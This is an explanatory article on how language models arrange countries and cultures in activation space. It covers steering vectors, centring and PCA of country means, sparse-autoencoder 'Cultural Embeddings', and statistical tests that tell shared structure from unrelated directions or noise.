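# How language models arrange countries and cultures in activation space

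## What a country representation is and which shapes are possible

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The network converts each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers and revises that list through a few dozen layers. Interpretability researchers, who study how such networks work internally, examine these numbers to find out what the model has computed about a text, and some look for representations of countries and cultures. A question about wedding customs in Japan produces different numbers from the same question about Brazil, and a country representation is the part of the internal activity that changes with the country. The representations of many countries might form something like a map, with neighbours close together and a few common axes, or they might amount to a list of separate labels.

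### From a prompt pair to a steering vector

An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer and one token position. The list usually has several thousand entries, and it can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions, called the activation space. Studies of culture mostly take activations from the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer takes as input and adds to. Because layers update the stream by addition, a researcher can also add a vector to it.

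Suppose a researcher gives a model the prompt "A guest gives the host a wrapped present. This interaction takes place in Japan. What should the host do with it?" A second prompt replaces "Japan" with "the United States". The middle sentence follows the wording that *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) uses to name a country in its test questions on social norms. The two prompts form a contrast pair, two inputs that differ in one concept. The researcher records the activation at the last token of each prompt, at the same layer, and subtracts the American activation from the Japanese one. Whatever the prompts share, such as the present, the host and the form of the question, largely cancels, leaving an arrow in activation space that points from the United States to Japan. A single pair gives a noisy arrow, so studies average the differences over many pairs with different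 situations.

Steering puts the arrow to use. While the model answers some other question, one that names no country, the researcher adds the arrow to the residual stream:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation, v is the arrow, now used as a steering vector, and α is a number that sets the steering strength. A positive α should move the answer towards Japanese customs, and a negative α should move it towards American ones.

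The technique suits concepts with two states. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of refusal, where a model either declines a request or complies, and a single direction is often enough to steer it. The paper notes that the category of countries has many members and may need a richer geometry. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) makes the same distinction with words. The pair "king" and "queen" gives a direction from male to female, but some concepts have no natural opposite. Countries such as Japan also have none.

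### What a single pair cannot settle

Projecting a third country's activation, such as South Korea's, onto the line from the United States to Japan gives one number, its position along that line. If the position is halfway, South Korea might lie between the two countries, or it might lie far off to one side, equally distant from both. Brazil and Nigeria could also be halfway, and that would not show whether they are near South Korea or near each other. The points that share a position on the line fill a space with only one dimension fewer than the whole activation space.

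The arrow from the United States to Japan is also ambiguous, because it can be read as "less American" as well as "more Japanese". If the American activation contains a component shared with Germany and Canada, the subtraction removes that component too, so the arrow also partly means "less Western". Separating these readings requires comparisons with more countries.

Each published study of steering vectors picks its own baseline. *Geometric Representations of African Languages* (2026) subtracts the average activation for a set of Western sentences from the average for each country. This can make two countries look related even when they have nothing special in common, because their arrows start from the same point. For example, if two African countries and the Western average are three points, all equally far apart, the arrows from the Western average to the two countries meet at an angle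 of 60 degrees.

In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead subtract the average of all the other countries. They do this among the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and then translate the result back into the residual stream. The meaning of the result depends on which other countries are included. Their list of 22 includes Australia, Canada, Ireland and the United States, as well as England, Scotland and the United Kingdom as separate entries, so a third of the baseline for Thailand comes from mainly English-speaking countries.

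Other pairs involve values. In one test, *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) contrasts an instruction to answer as someone from a given country who holds a certain value with one to answer as someone with the opposite values, so the resulting direction combines country and value. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs two opposed choices in the same situation without naming a country, so the resulting direction concerns a value that people anywhere might hold.

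A researcher who wants to compare many countries can represent each one as a single point, the country mean, which is the average activation over many texts or prompts about that country. This avoids having to choose a second country to compare each one against. Arif and colleagues compute a mean for each of 75 countries. Japan minus the United States is then one of thousands of possible differences, and researchers can measure how the whole set of points is arranged.

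### Country as a stand-in for culture

Most papers in this area have culture in their titles but use data about countries or languages. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) found no explicit definition of culture in any of the 90 papers it reviewed. Instead, 37 used geographical region as a proxy, 35 used language and 17 used both. *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) found that 36% of 57 papers used nationality as the proxy, and explained that nationality and surveys make it feasible to cover many cultures. *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 375 papers and likewise found that dataset builders rely more on coarse proxies than on frameworks from social science. Countries are also convenient for research on activations because their names are easy to swap in a prompt, and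 because the results can be compared with the World Values Survey, in which people in dozens of countries answer the same questions.

Cross-cultural researchers have long disputed whether country can stand in for culture. In *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016) argue that it can only if people within a country hold similar values and people in different countries hold different ones. Their pooled analysis of 558 studies is evidence against the first condition, since about 80% of the variation in cultural values lay within countries. They grant that schools, media and political institutions tend to stop at borders, which can make values cluster by country. But many borders never matched where different peoples lived. Britain created Nigeria, for example, in 1914 by merging two adjoining colonies for administrative convenience.

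Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021) reply in *On “Nationology”* that culture belongs to groups by definition, so differences between individuals are largely irrelevant. When they average World Values Survey answers by town or sub-national region, nations account for most of the variation, and ethnic, linguistic and religious groupings add almost nothing. This is compatible with the earlier finding, which concerns differences between individuals rather than between averages.

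A country mean in activation space is also an average, and the second argument protects it to that extent, since it may capture a real central tendency without measuring the spread around it. But it is an average over texts, and the people who wrote them need not come from the country. Zhou and colleagues argue that systems which mine text for what a group believes learn mainly stereotypes about that group, and the same worry applies to a vector computed from sentences about Nigeria. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) lists equating countries with cultures among six recurring faults in the field's benchmarks. Khanuja and colleagues acknowledge that they use countries as a proxy for cultures and add that their method accepts any other label for a culture. However, averaging and subtraction produce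 a vector for any grouping of texts, so the existence of a Nigerian vector is no evidence that the model treats Nigeria as one culture.

### Five shapes for four countries

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) defines a concept as a set of values with a distance between them. Years, for instance, lie along a line, and calendar dates lie around a circle. The paper shows that if a model maps values to directions in activation space continuously and one to one, the representation keeps the concept's topology, so the line becomes a curve and the circle becomes a loop. This guarantees very little for countries, because a finite set of values becomes a finite set of points. Any shape they form must come from the distances between those points.

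Japan, South Korea, the United States and Canada are enough to illustrate the main possible shapes. These four countries have six pairwise distances, two within regions and four across the Pacific.

If the model represents four countries as unrelated directions, all six distances are equal and the countries sit at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. An arrangement of any number of points that are all equally far from each other is called a regular simplex. Each additional country needs its own dimension, so 100 countries take up 99. Knowing where three countries lie then gives no clue to which other country is closest to them. There is a theoretical reason to expect something like this. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) recounts work in which categories end up at the corners of a simplex in the final layer of a classification network, and later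 work that finds an analogous geometry for next-token prediction. Any four points that do not share a plane form a tetrahedron, so only equal edges indicate a lack of structure. Noise can also produce this pattern. In several thousand dimensions, independent errors of similar size add roughly the same amount to every squared distance, so country means based on too few texts will look more equidistant than they are.

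A few shared continuous axes would instead place the countries on a flat sheet. Two scores per country might be enough, such as one for secular versus traditional values and one for self-expression. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) uses these two axes to plot the survey answers that models give for different countries. The sheet need not pass through the origin of activation space. Appapogu and colleagues write such an affine subspace as all points Lq + b, where the columns of L are the axes, q holds a country's scores and b is the offset on which the sheet is centred. With two axes, a researcher could define the plane using Japan, South Korea and the United States, and Canada, which was left out, should lie in it. In the regular tetrahedron, Canada would lie off that plane by about 0.82 of the distance between any two countries. With shared axes, the number of dimensions also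 stops growing as countries are added.

The sheet could also bend into a globe. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes such curved surfaces for continuous concepts, with nearby points close in meaning. A straight line from Japan to the United States would then run beneath the Pacific, and its midpoint would lie inside the globe, where there are no countries. For neighbours such as Japan and South Korea, the straight distance is almost the same as the distance along the surface. For distant pairs it is shorter, and between opposite points of the globe it is only 64% of the surface route. Modell and colleagues prove that length along the surface is proportional to distance in the concept if similarity between activations falls off with distance in the same way for all nearby values. They also explain that a model might bend a surface through more dimensions than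 it seems to need because the extra curvature lets later layers compute more functions of the position with linear operations. Finding such a surface for countries is harder than finding a curve for days or years, because the curve-fitting methods that Appapogu and colleagues test require values in order, and countries have no single order.

In a tree, Japan's position is a common centre plus a step to East Asia plus a step to Japan. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* cites the proposal that models encode hierarchy through perpendicular directions. If all the steps are perpendicular to each other and have length 1, Japan and South Korea are 1.41 apart, as are Canada and the United States, and all four distances across the Pacific are 2. A sheet or a globe would let those four distances differ. The tree takes up three dimensions, as the tetrahedron does,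 so counting dimensions cannot distinguish the two shapes. As the regional step shrinks to zero, the tree becomes the regular simplex.

Countries could also form local clusters, which are a looser arrangement. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) models activation space as a collection of regions, each with its own centre and its own few axes of variation. Japan and South Korea would share one region, and the United States and Canada would share another with different axes. An axis that orders the countries in the first region may then be useless in the second, so a single steering direction for "more formal" or "more religious" may not work worldwide. Unlike a tree, each region allows gradual differences within it. The clusters also don't have to follow borders, because several neighbouring regions can cover one broad concept in this model. Texts on Japanese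 cooking and on Japanese law might fall in different regions, and the country mean for Japan would then land in the gap between them. This split would be visible in the individual activations but not in the averages.

These shapes can overlap, as when countries follow a few shared axes and each also has a component of its own. The four countries here are a poor test for telling shapes other than the regular simplex apart, because Japan is close to South Korea, and Canada to the United States, on a map, on a globe, in a tree and in clusters. Australia is more informative because its position depends more on the shape. It belongs near Indonesia on a globe and near Britain on axes of cultural values, and in a tree it has to go on one branch or the other.

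## How to extract many country vectors at once

To find out whether a model places Australia nearer to Britain or to Indonesia, a researcher needs to extract a vector for each country with the same procedure. The researcher first computes each country's mean by averaging the model's activations at one fixed layer over texts labelled with that country. The published methods differ mainly in how they then remove what the countries share and choose a basis, a small set of directions that describes what is left, though some are mathematically the same.

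### Centring, and one country against the rest

Suppose there are K countries. Let mᵢ be the country mean for country i, and let m̄ be the average of all K means. The centred country vector is

vᵢ = mᵢ − m̄

The subtraction removes what the whole collection has in common, such as being in English and about social customs. The K centred vectors add up to zero, so each can be calculated from the others, and together they span at most K − 1 dimensions.

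Many papers instead compare each country with the average of the other countries:

rᵢ = mᵢ − (sum of the other means)/(K − 1)

The sum of the other means is Km̄ − mᵢ. Substituting this gives

rᵢ = mᵢ − (Km̄ − mᵢ)/(K − 1) = K/(K − 1) × (mᵢ − m̄) = K/(K − 1) × vᵢ

The two vectors therefore point in exactly the same direction, but the second is longer by a factor of 1.048 for 22 countries and 1.014 for 75. Khanuja and colleagues use the centred form to measure which country a response resembles and the one-against-the-rest form to steer. Adjusting the steering strength compensates for the difference in length.

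The identity holds only if every country counts equally. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026) applies the one-against-the-rest formula to languages, but pools all the sentences in the other languages before averaging. This makes little difference with its source, FLORES, which contains the same sentences translated into many languages. With uneven data, pooling measures each country from the average text rather than from the average country, and that average shifts towards the countries with the most texts.

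### Three countries by hand

The following country means are invented, and the space has only two dimensions.

| Country | Country mean | Centred vector | Mean minus average of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | (7, 4) | (2, 1) | (3, 1.5) |
| South Korea | (7, 2) | (2, −1) | (3, −1.5) |
| United States | (1, 3) | (−4, 0) | (−6, 0) |

The average of the three means is (5, 3). Every entry in the last column is 1.5 times the centred vector, because K/(K − 1) = 3/2 for K = 3.

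Japan and South Korea are equally far from the United States here. But if the researcher skips the centring, the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors) from the United States is 0.25 for Japan and 0.44 for South Korea. The angle depends on the position of the origin of activation space, which has no meaning for countries. After centring, the two cosine distances are equal. Arif and colleagues define a country's vector as the mean itself and compare countries by cosine distance, so their distances may partly reflect the position of the origin.

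Now suppose the United States has ten times as many texts as each of the other countries, and the researcher averages all the texts together. The centre moves from (5, 3) to (2, 3). Japan's vector becomes (5, 1) and South Korea's becomes (5, −1). The cosine between them rises from 0.60 to 0.92, so the two countries look much more alike even though their texts haven't changed.

### All the pairs together

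Appapogu and colleagues extend the contrast pair to many countries by taking the difference between the means of every two countries. Their 30 countries, five from each of six continents, give 435 differences. They stack these as the columns of a matrix and apply singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the direction along which the columns have the largest total squared length, then the best direction perpendicular to it, and so on. They use the leading directions as the basis.

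PCA on the country means gives the same basis. To see why, choose any direction and let pᵢ be the coordinate of country i's centred vector along it. These coordinates add up to zero. Expanding the squares and summing over all pairs gives

Σ(pᵢ − pⱼ)² = KΣpᵢ² − (Σpᵢ)² = KΣpᵢ²

The SVD maximises the left side, and PCA maximises Σpᵢ². The left side is K times Σpᵢ² in every direction, so both methods find the same directions in the same order. Only the singular values differ, by a factor of √K. The 435 differences contain no information beyond the 30 means, and they span at most 29 dimensions.

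In the worked example, the three differences are (0, 2), (6, 1) and (6, −1). Their squared horizontal components add up to 72, compared with 24 for the centred vectors, and their squared vertical components add up to 6, compared with 2. Both ratios are 3, the number of countries. The cross terms cancel, so the two axes are the principal directions. The horizontal axis separates the United States from the two Asian countries and accounts for 92% of the spread, while the vertical axis separates Japan from South Korea.

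Appapogu and colleagues use "PCA" for a different method, which takes the individual activations from 100 sentences per country instead of the country means. Its components therefore also capture differences between texts about the same country. If sentences about Egypt differ more from each other than Egypt differs from Morocco, a leading component may reflect a sentence's topic rather than its country.

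### Probes and factor analysis

A multi-class linear probe learns one weight vector per country and predicts the country whose vector gives the highest score for an activation. Appapogu and colleagues stack these weight vectors in a matrix, apply SVD and keep the leading directions. They use the average activation as the offset, because the offset needs one number per dimension of the activation and the probe's constant terms provide only one per country. They also test a variant with a penalty that pushes the weights into fewer dimensions.

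A probe finds directions that reliably tell countries apart, which may not be the directions in which the means differ most. Suppose that texts in the worked example scatter around their country mean with a standard deviation of 4 horizontally and 1 vertically. If the scatter is Gaussian and the same for every country, the best linear classifier divides each coordinate of a country's vector by the variance of the scatter along that axis. Japan's vector (2, 1) becomes (0.125, 1), South Korea's becomes (0.125, −1) and the American one becomes (−0.25, 0). The probe's leading direction is now the vertical axis, which separates Japan from South Korea, whereas PCA on the same means puts the split between Asia and America first. Both orders are valid, so any claim about the "main axis" of culture in a model depends on the method used.

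Factor analysis does not use the country labels. It models each activation as

x = μ + Lz + ε

where μ is the average activation, the columns of L are a few shared directions, z holds the text's scores on them, and ε is noise with its own variance in each coordinate. PCA may spend a component on a single noisy coordinate, while factor analysis can assign that variation to ε. However, it still has no way of knowing which shared variation concerns countries. Shafran and colleagues fit many local factor models to Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, and one of them covers continents and countries. Its centre promotes words such as "continent", "Europe" and "France". One of its directions promotes "Africa" and "Angola" along with "Ebola" and "malaria", so the region and the diseases in news about it share an axis. Another, which the paper labels South-East Asia, also promotes "Ceylon" and "Nepali".

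### Cultural Embeddings

Khanuja and colleagues build country vectors, which they call Cultural Embeddings, from the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Their texts come from CANDLE, a collection of short statements about cultures mined from the web. They keep the 22 countries with at least 500 statements and sample 100 statements for each. Most of these are common facts and all contain the country's name or a variant of it, so the researchers have GPT-4.1 write another 100 per country about less familiar customs, without naming countries, nationalities or cities. After a check by Gemini-2.5-Pro, 4,334 statements remain.

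For each statement, the method records how strongly every SAE feature responds at each token and keeps the maximum. It then calculates the mutual information between each feature's activation A and the country label C:

I(A; C) = Σ P(a, c) log [P(a, c) / (P(a)P(c))]

Mutual information measures how much a feature's activation reduces uncertainty about the country. In the paper's invented example, a rice feature responds only to Japanese statements and a baseball feature only to American ones, so both are informative. A breakfast feature responds equally for every country, so it has zero mutual information and is discarded. The method ranks features from all layers together and keeps the top ones until they account for 10% of the total mutual information. A country's prototype is the average of the retained features over its statements.

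The same example shows that a centred prototype describes a country only relative to the others in the set. Tea appears in both the British and the Japanese statements, but it is less prominent in the Japanese ones than in the average of the three countries. The response "A warm cup of tea" therefore has a cosine of 0.96 with the British prototype and −0.28 with the Japanese one. The negative score means that tea is a poor way to tell Japan apart from Britain and the United States, not that the model represents tea as foreign to Japan.

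The SAE's decoder is linear and turns a difference between prototypes into a steering vector. If the method kept every feature and averaged over tokens, this vector would therefore be close to the centred country vector, apart from the SAE's reconstruction error. Selecting features removes some of the shared material. Taking maxima puts features that peak at different words into one vector, a combination that may never have occurred at any single token.

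Before building the embeddings, Khanuja and colleagues checked that Gemma-2-9B distinguishes the 22 countries. They had a language model remove country names, nationalities and place names from the statements, then trained linear probes on Gemma's residual stream to predict the country. The best probe reached a macro-F1 of 53.2%, compared with 4.5% by chance. F1 combines how many of a country's statements the probe identifies with how often its guesses for that country are right, and macro-F1 is the average over countries. Probes at every layer scored above 30%, and their mistakes were often between related or neighbouring countries.

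This is good evidence that activations contain information about the country even without its name. It is weaker evidence that the model has inferred the country, because "gelato" and "maple syrup" remain after the rewriting, and a classifier that only counted words could use them too. But 53.2% probably understates what the activations contain, because many customs belong to several countries, as the paper points out, and the overlapping British labels leave some statements with more than one defensible answer.

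### Scoring features with and without the country

*Deciphering Cultural Representations in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Zou, Jiao and Hu, 2026) covers 14 cultures, two of which, Assam and Northern Nigeria, are parts of countries. It gives each SAE feature two scores per culture. The culture-specificity score is the feature's average activation on texts about the culture minus its average over the other 13. By the identity above, this score is 14/13 times the centred value, so centring would rank the features in the same order. The culture-injection effect compares the feature's activation on the same questions with and without the culture's name. A feature that responds to football might score highly on specificity for the United Kingdom because questions about the country often mention football, but its injection effect would be small.

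Khanuja and colleagues combine many features into one vector per country, whereas Zou and colleagues look for the few that matter most and argue that these capture culture rather than wording. As evidence, they show that the top features overlap more across paraphrases of a statement than across unrelated statements from different cultures. They also compare ordinary questions with fill-in-the-blank versions. In early layers, two cultures in the same format share more top features than one culture in two formats. This reverses from about layer 19. In the final layers, the top-five lists for the same culture in the two formats overlap by roughly 25%, against less than 10% for the baseline. An overlap of 25% means that the lists share two features out of the eight distinct features they contain together.

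The prompt examples in the paper keep the country's name in every paraphrase and in both formats, so a feature that only detects the word "China" would pass both tests. The injection effect even favours such features. Khanuja and colleagues tested for this more directly. When they selected features for Gemma-2-2B using only the CANDLE statements, 14.11% came from layer 0, where the model has barely begun to process context. The share fell to 0.17% when they added the name-free statements.

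Zou and colleagues also remove features to test whether the model's answers depend on them. At layer 23 of Gemma-2-9B, deleting the top ten features cut accuracy on multiple-choice questions about culture from 0.57 to 0.31, while deleting ten random features had little effect. This is a weak control because the paper reports that random features have activations close to zero, so deleting them changes almost nothing. Ten equally active features with no link to culture would be a better comparison. The most sensitive layer also varies by model. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the paper places it at layer 4, far below the layer where features begin to carry over between formats, so the features that matter most for that model's answers may be tied to wording.

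### What else ends up in a country mean

Country names can give a set of country means a geographic arrangement before the model has processed any context. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) studies static word vectors, which assign one fixed list of numbers to each word. A probe that predicts the locations of places from these vectors loses more accuracy without the directions spanned by country names than without those spanned by matched random words. A text that mentions Japan carries this information. To avoid the written name, Appapogu and colleagues use sentences that end with it, such as "The country that contains the Great Pyramid of Giza is", and read the activation just before it. But the activation still partly represents the name, because the model is about to produce it. The first token of the correct name is among the model's five most likely next tokens in 89% to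 97% of cases, depending on the model.

Topic is harder to remove. The top features that Khanuja and colleagues find distinctive of Russia concern sanctions and international relations, while those for Italy concern food. Steering from Italy to Russia would therefore partly change the topic from food to foreign policy. CultureLens, the benchmark that Arif and colleagues built, has a similar problem because each situation comes from one country's profile. For example, one Indonesian situation is about opening a present, while a Thai one is about criticising a colleague's plan. If an activation is roughly the sum of a country part and a situation part, the country mean also includes the average of that country's situation parts.

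Subtracting the activation for the same situation with no country named removes the situation part. Arif and colleagues calculate this difference to measure how far naming a country moves the model, but they use the plain means to calculate distances between countries. Another solution is to pair every situation with every country, which for CultureLens would take about 695,000 prompts instead of 9,261. Neither solution is complete, because the same act can be polite in one country and rude in another, and that effect depends on the combination of country and situation.

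Much of the text also comes from other language models. GPT-5 wrote the sentences for Appapogu and colleagues, GPT-4.1 wrote about half of those for Khanuja and colleagues, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro turned published country profiles into the CultureLens situations. If GPT-4.1 describes Thailand mostly through temples and food, the Thai vector in Gemma will reflect that emphasis. Automatic descriptions of SAE features need similar caution. In the catalogue of early-layer features for Cultural Embeddings, a feature listed for Thailand is automatically labelled as African countries and geography, and one listed for Australia is labelled as India. Either the labels are wrong or the features are not specific to Thailand and Australia.

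The wording of the prompt also affects the vectors. "I am from Egypt" identifies the user as Egyptian, while "This interaction takes place in Egypt" gives only the location, and the two can call for different answers. Averaging over several templates reduces such effects, provided that every country appears in every template. The language of the text also adds variation.

Uneven numbers of texts per country distort the lengths of the vectors, even with a common centre. The squared error in a country's mean is inversely proportional to the number of independent texts, so a country with 25 texts has four times the squared error of one with 100. On average, that error lengthens the country's vector and makes the country look more distinctive than it is. Khanuja and colleagues largely avoid this by sampling nearly equal numbers of texts per country. Equal samples cannot correct for differences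 in how much text about each country was in the model's training data.

Even with identical texts, two studies of the same model can find different arrangements of countries because they read activations from different layers or tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, Arif and colleagues use layer 16, Appapogu and colleagues use layer 19, Zou and colleagues steer at layer 4, and Khanuja and colleagues use features from every layer in one of their set-ups. The token position varies as well. Arif and colleagues read the point where the answer begins, so their vectors may reflect the advice the model is about to give. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* averages over all tokens in a sentence. For countries, that average would include the words before the country's name, whose activations cannot reflect the name because these models process text from left to right. Taking the maximum over tokens avoids diluting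 the vector in this way but tends to give higher values for longer texts. *Geometric Representations of African Languages* tests the effect of position by comparing vectors averaged over plain text with vectors from the last position of a chat prompt.

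## How to tell a structured subspace from unrelated directions

PCA returns a ranked list of directions for any set of country means, even when the countries have nothing in common. A researcher therefore has to know what PCA returns for unrelated countries before claiming that a model arranges countries along shared axes.

### What unrelated countries look like

In the null case, the K country means form a regular simplex. Centring leaves K vectors of equal length that all meet at the same angle. Call the length 1 and the cosine of the angle c. Because the centred vectors add up to zero, the dot product of any one of them with the whole sum is also zero. The vector itself contributes 1 to that total, and each of the K − 1 others contributes c:

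1 + (K − 1)c = 0, so c = −1/(K − 1)

For 75 countries, the cosine is −1/74, or about −0.014. It is negative because of centring, not because the countries are opposites.

PCA gives each principal component an eigenvalue, which here is the total squared length of the vectors along that component. A regular simplex is spread equally across its K − 1 dimensions, so the eigenvalues are all equal. With 75 countries, each of the 74 eigenvalues is 1.35% of the total.

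Structure appears in the spread of the pairwise cosines around their average, when some pairs are well above it and others well below. The average itself doesn't help detect structure. Centred vectors always sum to zero, so the average is −1/(K − 1) for any K centred vectors of equal length, however they are arranged.

Counting dimensions doesn't help either. The centred means of 75 countries always fit into 74 dimensions, so it isn't evidence of structure that they take up less than 2% of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B's activations. A perfect linear fit is just as uninformative. Unless the 75 means lie in fewer than 74 dimensions, a linear regression can match any 75 numbers exactly, whether they are latitudes or the number of letters in each country's name. High accuracy in identifying the country is also compatible with unrelated directions, since the corners of a simplex are easy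 to tell apart.

### How a shared part creates false similarity

Suppose that every country's vector also contains an identical part, perpendicular to the country-specific part and just as long. It might come from the prompt template, or from the fact that all the texts concern social customs. Each vector now has a squared length of 2. The dot product of two countries is 1 from the shared part and −1/74 from the specific parts, so their cosine is

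(1 − 1/74)/2 ≈ 0.49

The country-specific parts of the 75 vectors are as unrelated as before, but the shared part makes every pair look fairly similar. If the shared part is three times as long as the country-specific part, the cosine similarity between two countries rises to 0.90.

Centring removes the component that the vectors share, but subtracting an outside reference from them can add a new shared component. This produced the 60-degree angle (a cosine of 0.5) between two unrelated African countries.

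### Reading the eigenvalues

The participation ratio condenses the eigenvalues λ into one number:

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

It equals 1 if a single direction holds all the variation and K − 1 if all the eigenvalues are equal. Another common summary is the number of components needed to reach some share of the total variation, such as 70%. The table gives both for five invented arrangements of 75 countries. Its last column shows how much of a left-out country's vector, measured by squared length, lies in the span of the other 74 vectors.

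| Arrangement | Participation ratio | Components for 70% | Left-out country inside the span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular simplex | 74 | 52 | 0% |
| The same simplex with an equally long shared part, not centred | 3.9 | 31 | 49% |
| Tree: five regions of 15 countries, with perpendicular steps of equal length | 16.4 | 34 | 42% |
| Two shared axes plus an equally large country-specific part | 7.3 | 30 | 49% |
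| Two shared axes only | 2 | 2 | 100% |

Without centring, the unrelated countries in the second row look like a low-dimensional structure on all three measures. Even with correct centring, a single summary can mislead. In the fourth row, the participation ratio is about seven, but the 70% criterion gives 30 dimensions. The full list of eigenvalues explains the difference, because two are large and the other 72 are small and equal. In the tree, the directions with the four large eigenvalues separate the regions, and those with the 70 small ones separate countries within each region.

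Real activations complicate the comparison because they vary much more in some directions than in others. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) measures this in image encoders, networks that turn pictures into vectors. One of them, CLIP ViT-L/14, has 95 effective dimensions out of 768. If a language model's activations are similarly uneven, the positions of unrelated countries are too. For example, if activations in general have a participation ratio of 20, then 75 points drawn from them at random have a ratio of about 16, as low as the tree's.

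A baseline of random points that spread equally in all directions is too easy to beat, because a few directions dominate a model's activations anyway. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) uses such a baseline, in 2,560 dimensions, for the vectors of software tools that a model can call. The tool vectors need fewer components than the random points to reach 90% of the variance, but this could happen even if each tool had an unrelated position within the dominant directions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of how models represent languages, has better controls. Besides a random subspace, it tests the leading directions of activations, found without language labels, to show whether an effect is specific to language. The equivalent for countries would be to form 75 arbitrary groups of texts on the same subjects and repeat the whole analysis.

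Whitening erases the evidence of structure because it rescales every direction to have the same variance. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* proves that the leading k of d directions carry exactly k/d of the squared length after whitening, so in CLIP ViT-L/14 the share carried by the top 95 falls from roughly two thirds to 12%. The effect is more extreme for country means. Whitening 75 means by their own covariance makes all 74 eigenvalues equal, so the means form a regular simplex even if they originally formed a tree.

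### Comparing distances

A researcher can check whether the distances between countries match a known pattern, such as distances on a map or between survey answers, instead of counting dimensions. With 75 countries there are 2,775 distances to correlate. Each country appears in 74 of them, so they are not independent, and an ordinary significance test would overstate the evidence. The Mantel test avoids this by shuffling the country names on one of the two distance matrices, recalculating the correlation and repeating this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a correlation at least as high as the real one.

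The correlation measures the pattern of the distances but not how much they differ. If all squared distances lie between 1.98 and 2.02 and match the map perfectly within that range, the correlation is close to 1, although the arrangement is almost a regular simplex. Arif and colleagues find correlations of 0.28 to 0.52 between distances in three models and distances in the World Values Survey. A regular simplex with random errors would not produce these correlations, but they do not show whether shared structure accounts for most of the variation between countries or very little.

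Shuffling also assumes that countries are interchangeable under the null hypothesis. Neighbouring countries tend to resemble each other in language, religion, income and climate, so two measures that both vary smoothly across the world can correlate without being directly connected. Shuffling removes this smoothness, which makes the real correlation look more exceptional than it is. Measuring the correlation within regions, or controlling for geographic distance, reduces the problem.

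### Predicting left-out countries

A stricter test is to leave one country out, build the subspace from the rest and measure how much of the missing country's vector the subspace contains. In the null case, a regular simplex, the line from the centre of the other countries to the missing one is perpendicular to all the differences between the others, so the subspace contains none of it. With shared axes the subspace contains all of it, and with the tree it contains 42%, mostly the step to the region. Appapogu and colleagues similarly require a good method to recover a geometry that also contains unseen members of the concept.

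Khanuja and colleagues' list of countries has overlapping British entries, so leaving out the United Kingdom would be an easy test, because the United Kingdom can be predicted from England and Scotland whether or not the rest of the world has any structure. Leaving out a whole region at a time shows whether the axes extend beyond near-duplicates. This is a demanding test for a tree, because the step to a missing region can't be inferred from countries in other regions.

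### Separating countries from noise

All of these tests use estimated means. If the texts about a country have a total variance of σ² around its true mean, the average of n independent texts has an expected squared error of σ²/n. If σ² is 100 times the squared length of a typical country vector, about half of the apparent variation between countries is noise with 100 texts per country.

Noise that spreads equally over thousands of dimensions makes the countries look more equidistant, but noise concentrated in the directions where activations vary most adds a few large eigenvalues and makes the countries appear to share axes. Shuffling the country labels among the individual texts and recalculating the means estimates how large the eigenvalues would be from noise alone. A component of the real means is only worth interpreting if its eigenvalue clearly exceeds the corresponding one after shuffling.

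Split-half reliability provides another check. The researcher divides each country's texts randomly into halves A and B, calculates two sets of means and correlates the two sets of distances. The halves also give an estimate of each true squared distance that noise does not inflate on average, because the errors in A and B are independent:

(aᵢ − aⱼ) · (bᵢ − bⱼ)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two means for country i. This matters most for axes with similar eigenvalues. In a perfect simplex, any rotation of the axes is equally good, so small errors determine which direction PCA lists first. A researcher could still find a plausible name for that direction by looking at the countries at either end. Factor analysis has the same weakness for a different reason. Shafran and colleagues point out that rotating its factors leaves the fitted covariance unchanged, so it identifies the subspace but not the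 individual axes.

Vectors can be highly reliable without representing culture. If most of the texts about Russia are about sanctions, the vectors from both halves will reflect that topic. Splitting the texts by situation or source is more informative than splitting them at random. *Beyond Accuracy* removes topic more directly, using mathematical problems in several languages. It subtracts each problem's average activation across all translations, then applies PCA to the differences. Doing the same for countries would require the design that pairs every situation with every country.

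### Categories as polytopes and hierarchy as perpendicular steps

A theory of how models represent categories would predict which structure to look for. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, derive one for the final layer, where the model chooses the next token by comparing its activation with a vector for each token. They require that adding a vector for "animal" to the activation make animal words more likely without changing the relative probabilities of, for example, mammal and bird words. They prove that every animal word must then have the same dot product with the vector and every other word a dot product of zero, which gives the vector a definite length as well as a direction.

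A category such as {mammal, bird, reptile, fish} becomes a polytope, a solid with one corner for each member. Hierarchy becomes a set of right angles. The "animal" vector must apply equally to birds and mammals, so it has to be perpendicular to the difference between them. It is also perpendicular to the step from "animal" to "mammal". Applied to countries, this is the tree from the table, in which a vector for Asia would be perpendicular to the step from Asia to Japan and to the difference between Japan and South Korea.

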